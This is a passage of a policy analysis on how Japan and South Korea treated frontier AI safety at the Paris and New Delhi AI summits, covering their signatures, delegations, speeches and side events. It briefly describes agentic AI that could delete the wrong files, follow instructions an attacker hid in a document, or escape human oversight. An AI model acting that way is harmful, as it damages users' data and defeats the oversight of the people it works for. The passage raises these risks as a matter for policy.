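The other signatories include governments with very different records on frontier safety. China signed in Paris, although it had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement, which included passages on weapons and loss of control. India signed as co-chair, and The Wire reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called in Paris for "governance and standards" to manage risks. The declaration his government published a year later does not contain the word "risk". Canada and Australia, which both belong to the institutes' network, also signed.

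Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the network's ten founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them except the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Paris statement. The British government had hosted the Bletchley summit, the first on AI safety, and set up one of the first safety institutes, so a missing signature is poor evidence that a government does not take AI safety seriously.

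The Australian department's explanation of Australia's signature emphasizes safety more than the other official accounts do. The department describes the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It also reports that Australia worked in the summit's "Trust in AI" track to improve what those two summits had set up, including the network of safety institutes, the international scientific report on AI safety and the companies' frontier commitments. But the department credits this frontier safety work to the track, not to the statement. Australia is a fair example of a government that could endorse a weak text and still care about what the text left out.

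Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* reports that the Paris statement contains concrete plans based on the three values of the Seoul summit: safety, innovation and inclusion. Its examples are the statement's projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs, none of which concerns severe harm. A South Korean reader would learn from this article that Paris had continued the work of Seoul, but not that the statement had left out the earlier passages on weapons, loss of control and thresholds.

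The same article states that the United States and Britain stayed out because they saw the declaration as regulatory. That is a fair guess about the Americans, but it is not the reason the British gave. Britain made the only official criticism that the text was too weak, and the article's account leaves it out. If officials in Seoul understood the refusals this way, they would have seen a choice between some rules and none, and had no reason to ask whether signing was a step back on safety.

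### The Chinese ambassador and DeepSeek

Two days after the summit, China cited South Korea's signature while government agencies in Seoul were restricting access to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The agencies feared leaks of personal and confidential data, and South Korea's spy agency had urged precautions. On 13 February the Chinese ambassador, Dai Bing, made his first public comment since the restrictions began. According to Lokmat Times' *Chinese envoy cites South Korea's AI Action Summit action amid DeepSeek row* (2025), he wrote on X that China and South Korea had jointly signed the Paris statement, and that this reflected a shared commitment to the safe, sustainable and fair development of AI. He added that China would work with South Korea towards an "open, inclusive, beneficial and non-discriminatory environment" for AI.

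In the reported remarks, he did not explicitly ask Seoul to lift the restrictions, but using the word "non-discriminatory" in a country that is blocking a Chinese product implied criticism of them. Nothing in the Paris statement would stop a government from keeping a chatbot off its own computers. The statement's terms "open", "inclusive" and "safe" are so general that they can be used for almost any purpose.

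The episode also makes it harder to argue that South Korea had taken a position against Washington. In Paris, Vance had warned governments about cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. South Korea and China both signed a text that the United States had refused to sign, but in the same week South Korean agencies were doing roughly what Vance recommended. Signing had no visible effect on how the government treated a Chinese product on official computers. The restrictions weren't frontier safety work either, because the concern was where users' data went, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

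### New Delhi, where everyone signed

A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom joined Japan and South Korea in endorsing the New Delhi declaration. The list of endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has the United Kingdom at number 88 and the United States at 89. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that China, Iran and Russia had signed too. India wanted a long list, and according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), it delayed the declaration by a day to collect more names. Since the United States, Russia and Iran were all willing to endorse the declaration, Japan's and South Korea's endorsements are no evidence of how either country views frontier risk.

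The American position had, if anything, hardened since Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches the companies that already lead, and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also doubted that the summits had changed as much as their names, which had gone from safety to action to impact.

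The contents of the New Delhi declaration explain the United States' endorsement better than its non-binding form alone. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance, but the Paris statement was non-binding too. The Paris signatories also reaffirmed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which Kratsios singled out for its "general atmosphere of fear", and made sustainability and the coordination of international governance priorities. The New Delhi declaration leaves out the UN dialogue, promises to respect national sovereignty and relies on voluntary measures by industry. It also makes a case for trust that Kratsios made himself when he called a lack of trust one of the two main limits on American adoption.

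Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was harsher. She told AFP that the United States' endorsement, after it had held out in Paris, showed an agenda that was "AI-industry approved". That is a reasonable judgement of the text but a little hasty, since a government can also endorse a declaration to please its host, and the United States signed a separate AI declaration with India that same week. It would be a mistake to apply the judgement to every government that endorsed the declaration, since Australia and Canada did so too.

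Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its objections that the Paris statement was too vague on global governance and too light on national security. The New Delhi declaration contains less on governance and hardly anything on national security. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights days after he returned from India. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he described a shift since Bletchley from abstract, very long-term questions to "the lived experience of people", and called it "very helpful". He gave child safety and violence against women and girls as examples of risks governments had discussed in New Delhi. A committee member asked whether Britain's wish for a technology deal with the United States was pulling it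 away from other countries. Narayan replied that he had also spent time in South Korea and had met the Australian, French and Norwegian ministers in India.

So British ministers had moved some way towards the view they had seemed to criticise in Paris. Britain had refused to sign the weak Paris statement but endorsed a weaker one in New Delhi. Yet Narayan also told the committee that the country's AI Security Institute still assesses models before release, and that he had helped to launch the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi with Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who leads it.

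## Whom did the two governments send to Paris, and what did they say there?

South Korea's science minister led its delegation to Paris and gave a speech about AI's electricity use. Japan sent a more junior politician, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, and the official Japanese accounts record no speech by him. Neither government is on record as raising frontier risk at the summit. The subject came up most directly at a side event for experts that a Tokyo-based research centre helped run.

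### The South Korean delegation

Yoo Sang-im, the Minister of Science and ICT, headed South Korea's delegation. Ko Hak-soo, chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, was due to go with him. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* also named Naver chief executive Choi Soo-yeon, Samsung Electronics chief technical officer Cheun Kyung-whoon, and LG AI Research president Bae Kyung-hoon. President Yoon had been suspended since his impeachment in December, so a cabinet minister was a respectable choice to lead the delegation.

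Samsung and Naver had both promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The South Korean government could have reinforced the Seoul commitments by asking the two companies to present their frameworks in Paris, but no account of the delegation mentions such a request or presentation. The Korea Times expected the main topic to be DeepSeek, which had startled the industry a few weeks earlier.

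Choi had the most prominent role of anyone from either country. A December 2025 briefing from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists her as a panellist in the leaders' session on 11 February, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, the prime minister of Finland and the head of the International Energy Agency. The list includes no speaker from Japan and no South Korean official, although it ends with "and others".

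### Yoo's speech and meetings

Yoo spoke on 10 February in a session called "Scaling a Competitive and Sustainable AI Ecosystem Worldwide". The other speakers included Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, Aiman Ezzat of the consulting firm Capgemini, and the director-general of the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an international organisation based in Seoul (GGGI, 2025).

Yoo spoke about AI's power consumption. According to Asia Business Daily, he cited recent research that the world's AI systems already use about as much electricity as a whole country, and said some studies projected that this would rise as much as tenfold. The comparison is imprecise because the article doesn't name the country, and some countries use thousands of times more electricity than others. As a solution, he presented South Korea's plan to develop high-performance, low-power AI chips.

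He then presented four domestic policies as a contribution to sustainable AI:

- the AI Basic Act, which he called the second law of its kind in the world;
- a National AI Computing Center, which the government planned to set up that year with private partners;
- AI education, from primary school to the training of top specialists;
- the Digital Inclusion Act, which he linked to social and economic sustainability.

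He ended by proposing international cooperation on sustainable AI.

None of the reported speech concerned frontier safety. A chip that uses less electricity for the same calculation makes a model cheaper to run, but it doesn't affect whether the model can escape human oversight or help someone make a pathogen. If anything, cheaper computing gives more people access to capable models. The AI Basic Act could have prompted a remark on dangerous models, but the report mentions it as one item in a list about sustainability.

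This is weak evidence of indifference. The French organisers had made the environment one of the summit's main objectives and had put Yoo in a session about it, so a speech on biological weapons would have been off topic. The ministers' agreement in Seoul had also covered low-power chips, and Yoo's predecessor had promised progress on them there. Yoo was continuing the part of the Seoul agenda that helps an industry in which South Korea is strong.

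His private meetings are slightly better evidence because he had more say over their agendas. He met Lynn Parker of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to review their countries' cooperation in science and technology and exchange information on AI policy. He also met the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, security and democracy, and Singapore's minister for digital development. Asia Business Daily reported that these talks included joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards, and work under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

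The United States, the EU and Singapore all belonged to the institutes' network, so each meeting was a chance to discuss joint testing of frontier models. The published accounts mention no such discussion, but they are short summaries based on a ministry announcement, and "AI policies" could cover almost anything. Still, the ministry chose to mention technology development, standards and research cooperation.

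### Who represented Japan?

It is harder to establish who spoke for Japan. The communications ministry's briefing lists Matsumoto, the Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs, and Imagawa, a senior communications ministry official, among the attendees, but doesn't state who led the delegation. Matsumoto probably did, since he is listed first and is the only politician named.

A parliamentary vice-minister is a member of parliament who holds the third political post in a ministry, below the minister and the state minister. Japan had sent someone of the same rank to the ministers' meeting in Seoul, though from a different ministry. Prime Minister Kishida had also addressed the leaders in Seoul by video, but there is no record of a similar message from his successor, Ishiba Shigeru, to the Paris summit.

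Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes only that Japan "actively participated" in the summits to contribute to discussions on international AI governance. It gives no example from Paris. Neither ministry's account includes or summarizes a speech by Matsumoto or Imagawa. They may well have spoken, since much of what delegates say in working sessions and private meetings is never published. It is unknown what, if anything, Japan said in Paris about frontier risk.

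In *Statement from Former Japanese Minister of Economic Security Sanae Takaichi*, Takaichi (2025) addressed a session on AI in government for the Boston Global Forum, an American think tank. The text looks like an official Japanese speech at the summit, but she held no government post in February and signed it as a former minister. She became prime minister later that year. She argued that governments should use AI to provide services around the clock, and warned of cyber threats to AI systems, manipulated data and the difficulty of setting international standards. These warnings are mostly about protecting a government's own systems.

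### What the communications ministry saw in Paris

Japan's communications ministry wrote that the summit's focus seemed to have shifted from "safety" to "opportunity", which it explained as innovation, research and investment. It wrote both words in English in a Japanese sentence, directly after noting how much attention Vance's speech had attracted. Vance had contrasted the same two words. CSIS similarly described a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", by which it meant adoption.

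The ministry did not say whether it welcomed the shift, but its summary of the Paris statement gives some indication. The summary has six points: safe and trustworthy AI that respects human rights, the use of existing efforts such as the Hiroshima AI Process, the public good, innovation, the participation of many different groups, and help for developing countries. It mentions Japan's own process but leaves out the paragraph that commends Bletchley and Seoul for their work on AI safety. That paragraph was the statement's only link to the earlier work on severe risks, and the ministry would probably have mentioned it if it cared about this link.

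A Japanese ministry briefing from ten months after the Paris summit recorded a break with the earlier summits, while Asia Business Daily told its South Korean readers that the Paris statement carried out the values of the Seoul summit. The Japanese account is more accurate. It also means that Japan's later decisions can't be put down to a failure to notice the break, although officials may have seen it less clearly at the time of the summit.

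### Japan's side events

Japan was more active in events around the summit than at the summit itself. On 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process began operating with an official side event at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The process's code of conduct had lacked a way for outsiders to see what companies say they do to follow it, and the framework provides one.

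It works through a questionnaire on the OECD's website. An organisation that takes part has to answer every question accurately and update its answers once a year, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the communications ministry, the questions fall under seven headings:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and information security;
- reporting openly on advanced AI systems;
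- governance and the handling of incidents;
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content;
- research on safety and on reducing risks to society;
- benefits to people and the world.

This is work on AI safety, and some of it bears on frontier safety. Under the first heading, a developer could describe how it tests whether a model helps with weapons, or how it checks a chatbot for rude answers, because one sample question is how companies themselves define and classify AI risks. The framework has no threshold or pass mark, so a company can't fail. It is closer to a public register than to the promises in the Seoul commitments.

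The first answers appeared on 22 April 2025, from 19 organisations, including seven Japanese companies. By November the ministry counted nine Japanese companies, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had also taken part. The only South Korean respondent was Fayston Preparatory School. Samsung, Naver and LG did not take part. Their absence is awkward for South Korea, which had backed the Hiroshima code in Seoul. However, participation was voluntary, and the two companies that had signed the Seoul commitments may have thought that these covered the same issues.

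The other side event dealt more closely with frontier risk. On 11 February the French computer science institute Inria hosted a meeting of GPAI experts at the Paris Santé Campus, in which GPAI's Tokyo centre played a large part. *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025), from NICT, the Japanese research institute that houses the centre, describes the programme. The centre presented the results of a three-track AI safety project from 2024. Yoshinaga Kyoko of Keio University reported on technical safety and data governance. Cyrus Hodes, who co-led the project, presented a map of work on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The map came with a database of technologies and other responses to AI risks from more than 500 organisations. The centre planned to publish the database on the OECD's website.

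A second session dealt with agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University introduced the subject and its possible risks. The participants then discussed the need for ways to control systems that act on their own and set their own goals. This concern overlaps with what the ministers in Seoul had called evading human oversight. The Tokyo centre was about to start its own project on agentic AI.

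These sessions are the best evidence that people connected with Japan raised frontier safety in Paris, but they are modest evidence of the Japanese government's own views. The speakers were academics and staff of expert centres, who don't speak for ministers, and NICT mentions no Japanese minister or ministry official among them. A government can fund such a centre without sharing its concerns.

### Which other documents did the two countries join?

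Governments and their agencies published several other texts around the summit, and a country could have used one of them to support something the main statement left out.

The most important document for Japan was the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a treaty it signed on 11 February together with Canada. Eleven others had already signed it, according to *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty* by Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The United States and the United Kingdom had signed on the first day, in September 2024. Both refused to sign the summit statement, which Japan signed within a day of signing the treaty.

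A treaty is a more serious step than the Paris statement because it legally binds the countries that ratify it. But this convention has a different purpose from frontier safety. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it applies to the use of AI by public bodies and by companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Countries must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide remedies for people whose rights have been violated. The convention does not cover national defence.

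The convention is designed for cases such as a welfare office using an AI system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. It is poorly suited to a private developer whose model could help with a biological weapon, because nobody's rights are violated until someone uses the weapon, and the government could deal with the company by other means.

South Korea was not among the signatories that the foreign ministry listed in April 2025, but that is weak evidence of its views, because it was not one of the 57 countries that negotiated the text. Japan, an observer at the Council of Europe, had taken part in the negotiations, which began in 2022.

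On 11 February, South Korea's privacy commission issued a narrower joint statement, on AI and data governance, with the data-protection authorities of Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Japan did not join it. The statement concerns personal data, not dangerous capabilities, and South Korea's participation fits Ko's place in the delegation.

*Paris AI Action Summit* (Tilenni, 2025) lists neither Japan nor South Korea as a partner in Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that France announced at the summit. Current AI's members are nearly the same countries that founded the platform in the Paris statement.

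In the table, "not established" means that the accounts of the two delegations don't settle the question.

| Document | Subject | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes | No |
| Data-protection authorities' joint statement | Personal data and AI | No | Yes |
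| Current AI | Public-interest AI | No | No |
| French-led paper on cyber risks | Security of AI | Not established | Not established |
| Declaration on human control of weapons | Military AI | Not established | Not established |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Environmental effects of AI | Not established | Not established |

GGGI's membership in the coalition (last row) doesn't make the South Korean government a member. GGGI has its headquarters in Seoul, and its South Korean director-general shared a panel with Yoo, but it is an international organisation with 49 member states.

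The three open rows matter less than they seem to. The coalition concerns reporting and reducing AI's environmental costs. The weapons declaration concerns whether a person decides when to use force, rather than whether a general-purpose model escapes its developer's control. That question arises even with a fairly simple targeting system. The cyber paper could have some bearing on frontier safety, but protecting AI systems from hackers is a different task from testing whether a model can carry out a large attack.

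### Rank and effort

Judging by rank, South Korea seems to have taken the Paris summit more seriously than Japan did. It sent a cabinet minister, Yoo, who ranked two levels above Japan's parliamentary vice-minister. Yoo also had a place on the programme and at least three meetings with senior foreign officials. Japan's representation looks especially modest beside that of the 31 countries that, by the communications ministry's count, sent a president, prime minister or deputy.

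The reason may simply be that Japan's parliament debates the budget in February and expects ministers to attend. But Japan was also preparing for the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group, which it held at a hotel in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February, just over two weeks after Paris. Ishiba opened the meeting with a video message, and the digital minister, Taira, also sent a video. Kiuchi, a minister in the Cabinet Office, and Adachi, the communications ministry's state minister, took part, as did Imagawa, who had been in Paris. About 40 countries and regions sent representatives.

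The communications ministry's March 2025 briefing was meant to cover international developments on AI, but it discusses only the Tokyo meeting and doesn't mention Paris. This is one set of slides, and it may reflect only what a committee had asked to hear about that month. But the senior politicians who missed Paris did take part, in person or by video, in a process that Japan had started and still led.

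The ministry reported that participants in Tokyo discussed the opportunities and risks of AI, how to govern it and how countries could work together, and that they welcomed Japan's leadership. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks, was one of the sixteen organisations that joined a new group of supporting partners. The ministry's account does not mention any discussion of weapons, loss of control or thresholds, so Japan's greater effort in Tokyo went into the Hiroshima AI Process and served frontier safety only indirectly.

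## Whom did the two governments send to New Delhi, and what did they say there?

Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, addressed the New Delhi summit by video, and her special advisor Uno Yoshimasa attended in person. South Korea sent Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who gave a speech, met the head of the AI company Anthropic and co-chaired a meeting of GPAI. In their published remarks, neither Takaichi nor Bae mentioned weapons, loss of human control or the testing of frontier models. Outside those remarks, according to one South Korean report, Bae discussed cooperation on AI safety with Anthropic. Japan co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI.

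### Takaichi's video message

India had wanted Japan's prime minister to attend in person, and Modi invited Takaichi's predecessor, Ishiba, while visiting Tokyo in August 2025, according to The Tribune's *PM Modi invites Japanese PM Ishiba for AI Impact Summit in India* (2025). Takaichi sent a video message, which was part of the leaders' session on 19 February, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The presidents of France, Brazil and Switzerland travelled to New Delhi.

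*AI Impact Summit Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* is under 500 words long in English (Takaichi, 2026). Takaichi described the summit's goal as using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet, and said that Japan "fully supports this vision". Guests normally praise their host, so her explanation of why Japan cares about safety is more informative. She argued that countries need an ecosystem of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" to promote innovation and economic and social development, and that "trustworthiness" is the key to this ecosystem. In this argument, safety is a means to adoption, as it is in the New Delhi declaration. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly summarised the declaration's third pillar as a foundation for maximising social and economic benefits.

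Takaichi used the words "trustworthy" and "trustworthiness" eight times, not counting a heading, and the word "risks" once, when she said the ecosystem should be one that "minimizes the risks posed by AI, including those related to information security". Information security usually means protecting data and computer systems from theft or tampering. Even a fairly weak model could cause a failure of information security, for example if a company connected a chatbot to its customer records and an attacker tricked it into revealing them. The phrase could also cover a large cyberattack carried out by a frontier model, but nothing else in the message suggests that she had this in mind. The emphasis on information security was probably her own, since she had also warned about attacks on AI systems and manipulated data in her statement for the Boston Global Forum at the time of the Paris summit.

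Most of the rest concerned the Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's work abroad. The Friends Group then had 60 members, an Indian AI company had just joined the process's partners, and ministers from the group would meet in Tokyo in March. Japan was building AI ecosystems with India, the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Takaichi said this involved AI that reflects local languages and cultures, training, joint research, solutions to local problems and, last, "ensuring the safety of AI". She called AI the pillar of her growth strategy and promised to promote public and private investment. She closed by saying that Japan wanted to host a summit, but did not give a theme for it.

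She did not mention the following:

- frontier models, or any difference between them and other AI;
- biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control;
- risk thresholds, or the evaluation of models before release;
- the Bletchley and Seoul summits;
- Japan's AI safety institute, or the institutes' network.

The institute is the hardest of these omissions to excuse. Japan had promoted it at the ministers' meeting in Seoul, and a sentence about it would have suited a speech on trust without offending anyone, including the Americans.

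Summaries of the message dropped even the remark about risks. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's four-point summary covers trustworthiness, the Friends Group, the Global South, investment and the plan to host a summit, but omits the sentence on minimising risks. Jiji Press's *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (2026) presented the coming Tokyo meeting as one on the "utilization" of AI, a word Takaichi had not used.

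She later agreed to more specific language. In the July 2026 *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence* (published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), she and Modi recognised that "highly capable frontier AI models possess advanced cyber capabilities" and that this creates risks of misuse. India had also hosted the February summit, so deference to India is not a good explanation for her vagueness there.

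### Japan's role in the safety working group

Japan co-chaired the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group, one of the seven groups that prepared the summit, which gave it a better opportunity to influence the summit's work on safety than a short video did. The group met in Chennai on 11 December 2025. *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the programme from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists a 20-minute keynote address by Iida Yoichi, Japan's co-chair.

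The meeting was about an open repository of safety tools, datasets and benchmarks, and about how countries of the Global South could put principles of AI governance into practice. Iida's address came directly before the panel on the second subject. Neither subject was specifically about severe risks, but the provisional list of panellists included people who work on them, from the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. The programme also set aside time for two closed roundtables, where severe risks may well have come up.

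In December the organisers called the repository the "AI Safety Commons", but by the summit it had become the "Trusted AI Commons". The word "safety" also disappeared from the declaration. Japan, as co-chair, was well placed to object, but whether it did is unknown.

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, describes a separate framework document for the Commons that fills some of the gaps in the declaration. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors take part voluntarily. The planned contents include evaluation tools, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Twenty-two countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by February 2026. CPPR names seven of the countries, including Japan but not South Korea, which could be among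 the other fifteen.

The working group also wrote a Guidance Note on AI Governance, so it produced two of the twelve documents presented in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*. Co-chairing such a group takes months of an official's time, and Japan put more effort into the summit's safety theme than almost any other guest. Most of that effort went into ordinary safety. CPPR gives the example of a government in Nigeria or Tanzania using the Commons to check whether an AI system used in procurement is fair. Red-teaming tools could also help with severe risks if someone contributes tools made for that purpose.

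Japan's acceptance of the declaration is also somewhat harder to excuse because Japan co-chaired the working group on the theme where a sentence on biological weapons or loss of control would have belonged. But it isn't clear how much the group contributed to the declaration's three sentences on that theme, so this justifies only mild criticism.

### Bae's speech

Bae led the South Korean delegation as deputy prime minister and minister of science. He had still been president of LG AI Research at the time of the Paris summit, so he knew about frontier risk even if he said nothing about it in New Delhi.

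The Korea Times (2026) reported that, before leaving for India, he described the summit as an opportunity for South Korea to "lead in global AI governance" and to expand its AI diplomacy with the Global South. His ministry wanted to concentrate on AI's "social impact". The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Attends India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave the themes of the earlier summits as "Safety" in Britain, "Innovation and Inclusion" in South Korea and "Action" in France. It listed safety only for the British summit, although safety was also one of the Seoul summit's three themes. The newspaper may have shortened the list itself or taken it from the ministry.

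Bae spoke on 19 February, the first of the ministers and senior officials who followed the leaders. The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) garbles some phrases, but the topics are clear. He recalled that South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit and called the New Delhi meeting a "pivotal transition" from the commitments made in Seoul to "tangible action and measurable impact". He listed his country's strengths, from semiconductors to specialised services, and said it was deploying AI in healthcare, manufacturing, education, public safety and finance. He praised the New Delhi declaration and called the seven Chakras "a common roadmap for action".

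Bae's account is too generous to New Delhi. The summit's declaration did not address the risk thresholds planned in Seoul or the outside evaluation of frontier models, and all of his examples of action were uses of AI. South Korea had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its minister was the natural person to ask what had happened to the thresholds. Instead, he presented the move away from that work as its fulfilment.

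The word "risk" does not appear in the transcript of his speech, and "safety" appears only in "public safety", as a field in which South Korea uses AI. He came closest to discussing either when he said that his government was balancing innovation with accountability through the AI Basic Act, which had taken effect in January.

Bae's silence is better evidence than Yoo's in Paris, because Yoo spoke in a session on sustainable AI, while Bae spoke in a general session and could choose his subject. In the same session as Bae, Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, announced support for LawZero, a project led by Yoshua Bengio to build AI systems that can police other AI systems. The control of advanced AI was therefore an acceptable subject for a minister to raise there.

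### Bae's meetings with Anthropic and Kratsios

On the same day, Bae met with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. DigitalToday (2026), a South Korean technology news site, reported that they discussed the outlook for industry and "cooperation in AI safety", focusing on Claude Cowork, an AI agent the company had released in January. This is the only reported conversation in New Delhi about AI safety between a senior politician from either country and a company that builds frontier models.

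It is hard to know what the conversation covered. IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026), which relies on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, identifies the other participant as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and mentions only cooperation in the AI industry. An agent raises questions of control because it could delete the wrong files or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Bae and Amodei may have discussed those problems, tests for far more dangerous capabilities, or potential sales of the product to South Korean firms.

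In his speech to the summit that day, Amodei spoke of the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026). Bae therefore met someone who had publicly named two of the standard frontier risks. I would expect a ministry that wanted credit for work on frontier safety to mention those risks in its account of the meeting, but the published versions mention neither.

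Bae also held talks with the technology ministers of Singapore and India, and with Michael Kratsios of the White House. He and Kratsios compared their AI policies and discussed how to carry out a technology agreement their countries had concluded the previous autumn, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026). Kratsios had come to tell the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, which Bae had said he wanted South Korea to lead. The newspaper does not report that they discussed this disagreement. In Paris, South Korea's science minister had met an official from the same White House office with a similar agenda.

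### The GPAI council

South Korea had more influence over the GPAI council meeting on 20 February than over anything else in New Delhi, because Bae co-chaired it with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. India's technology ministry hosted the meeting alongside the summit. Japan and South Korea were both among GPAI's fifteen founding members in 2020, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

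Bae told the other members that AI policy must move beyond "discussions of potential" towards "responsible use and the creation of tangible outcomes". "Responsible use" refers to the responsibility of people who use AI, whereas frontier safety depends largely on what developers do before they release a model. He then presented South Korea's work on computing infrastructure, data and talent. According to The Asia Business Daily, the participants agreed on the importance of accountable AI systems, a stable supply of computing power and the capacity to carry out policy.

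The co-chairs' summary, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (OECD, 2026), sets out the projects that members wanted to prioritise. The table shows how each could serve frontier safety and why it might not.

| Project | Possible use for frontier safety | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Easier and wider use of the Hiroshima reporting framework, including its scope | Developers could report how they test for severe harms | Answers are voluntary and nobody can fail |
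| Analysis of new developments, including agentic AI | Could examine systems that evade human oversight | No mention of that question |
| Live data on computing capacity and AI investment, and more tracking of public policy | Could show where companies are able to train frontier models | Capacity figures don't show what anyone trains |
| More open-source tools, partly for the Trusted AI Commons | Could include tests for dangerous capabilities | The most sensitive tests can't be public |
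| An AI policy toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI | Could include advice on severe risks | Its stated purpose is to help economies benefit from AI |
| Study of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors | Very little | Concerned with adoption |

The reporting framework is the most promising of these projects. The members want to improve its scope and participation, and a wider scope could mean direct questions about biological weapons or loss of control. The framework was a slightly awkward topic for Bae because South Korean companies had taken little part in it. He could have helped both the framework and the Seoul commitments by persuading Samsung, Naver or his former employer to fill in the questionnaire, but the summary contains no such pledge.

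Harayama Yuko, who heads GPAI's Tokyo centre, told the council about a GPAI project called Agentic AI. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says she reported on the choice of companies for a survey of case studies and on the survey's scope. The project is less related to frontier risk than its name suggests. A survey like this can show how firms use agents and what goes wrong in everyday work, but it can't show whether a more capable agent would try to escape its operators' control, because that requires experiments on the models themselves.

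Such a council works by agreement among dozens of governments, so the co-chairs could not put their own priorities into the summary without the others' consent. But a co-chair can propose a topic or mention it in his own speech. In the reported parts of his remarks, Bae neither proposed severe risks as a topic nor mentioned them.

### Severe risks elsewhere at the summit

Frontier risk came up often in New Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Altman also suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI possibly within five years. IAPS contrasts these forecasts with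 the declaration, which does not address frontier AI. The speeches by Takaichi and Bae did not address it either.

AI Safety Connect ran three events during the summit. At one, on the evening of 19 February, companies, financial institutions, researchers and government representatives met to discuss how industry could shape frontier safety practices. LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group Convene Industry Leaders to Address Frontier AI Safety* describes the event. Some Japanese or South Korean officials may have attended, but neither government is known to have organised or spoken at a session on severe risks during the summit.

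### Rank, vocabulary and initiative compared with Paris

More senior figures spoke for both governments in New Delhi than in Paris. Japan had sent a parliamentary vice-minister to Paris, with no recorded speech. For New Delhi, there was a published speech by its prime minister, although the person who attended was still only an adviser. South Korea sent a minister, Yoo, to Paris and a deputy prime minister, Bae, to New Delhi. That difference is smaller than it looks, since Bae ran the same ministry as Yoo and had the additional title. By 2026 South Korea also had an elected president in office again, but he left the summit to Bae.

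Takaichi's wording was slightly better than Bae's, because she at least said that AI poses risks and that Japan wants to minimise them. But her message was worryingly weaker than Kishida's at the Seoul summit, where he told leaders that international governance to mitigate AI's risks was urgent. Takaichi conveyed none of that urgency. Bae spoke about shared prosperity and results, which was broader than Yoo's talk of chips and electricity but no closer to frontier safety.

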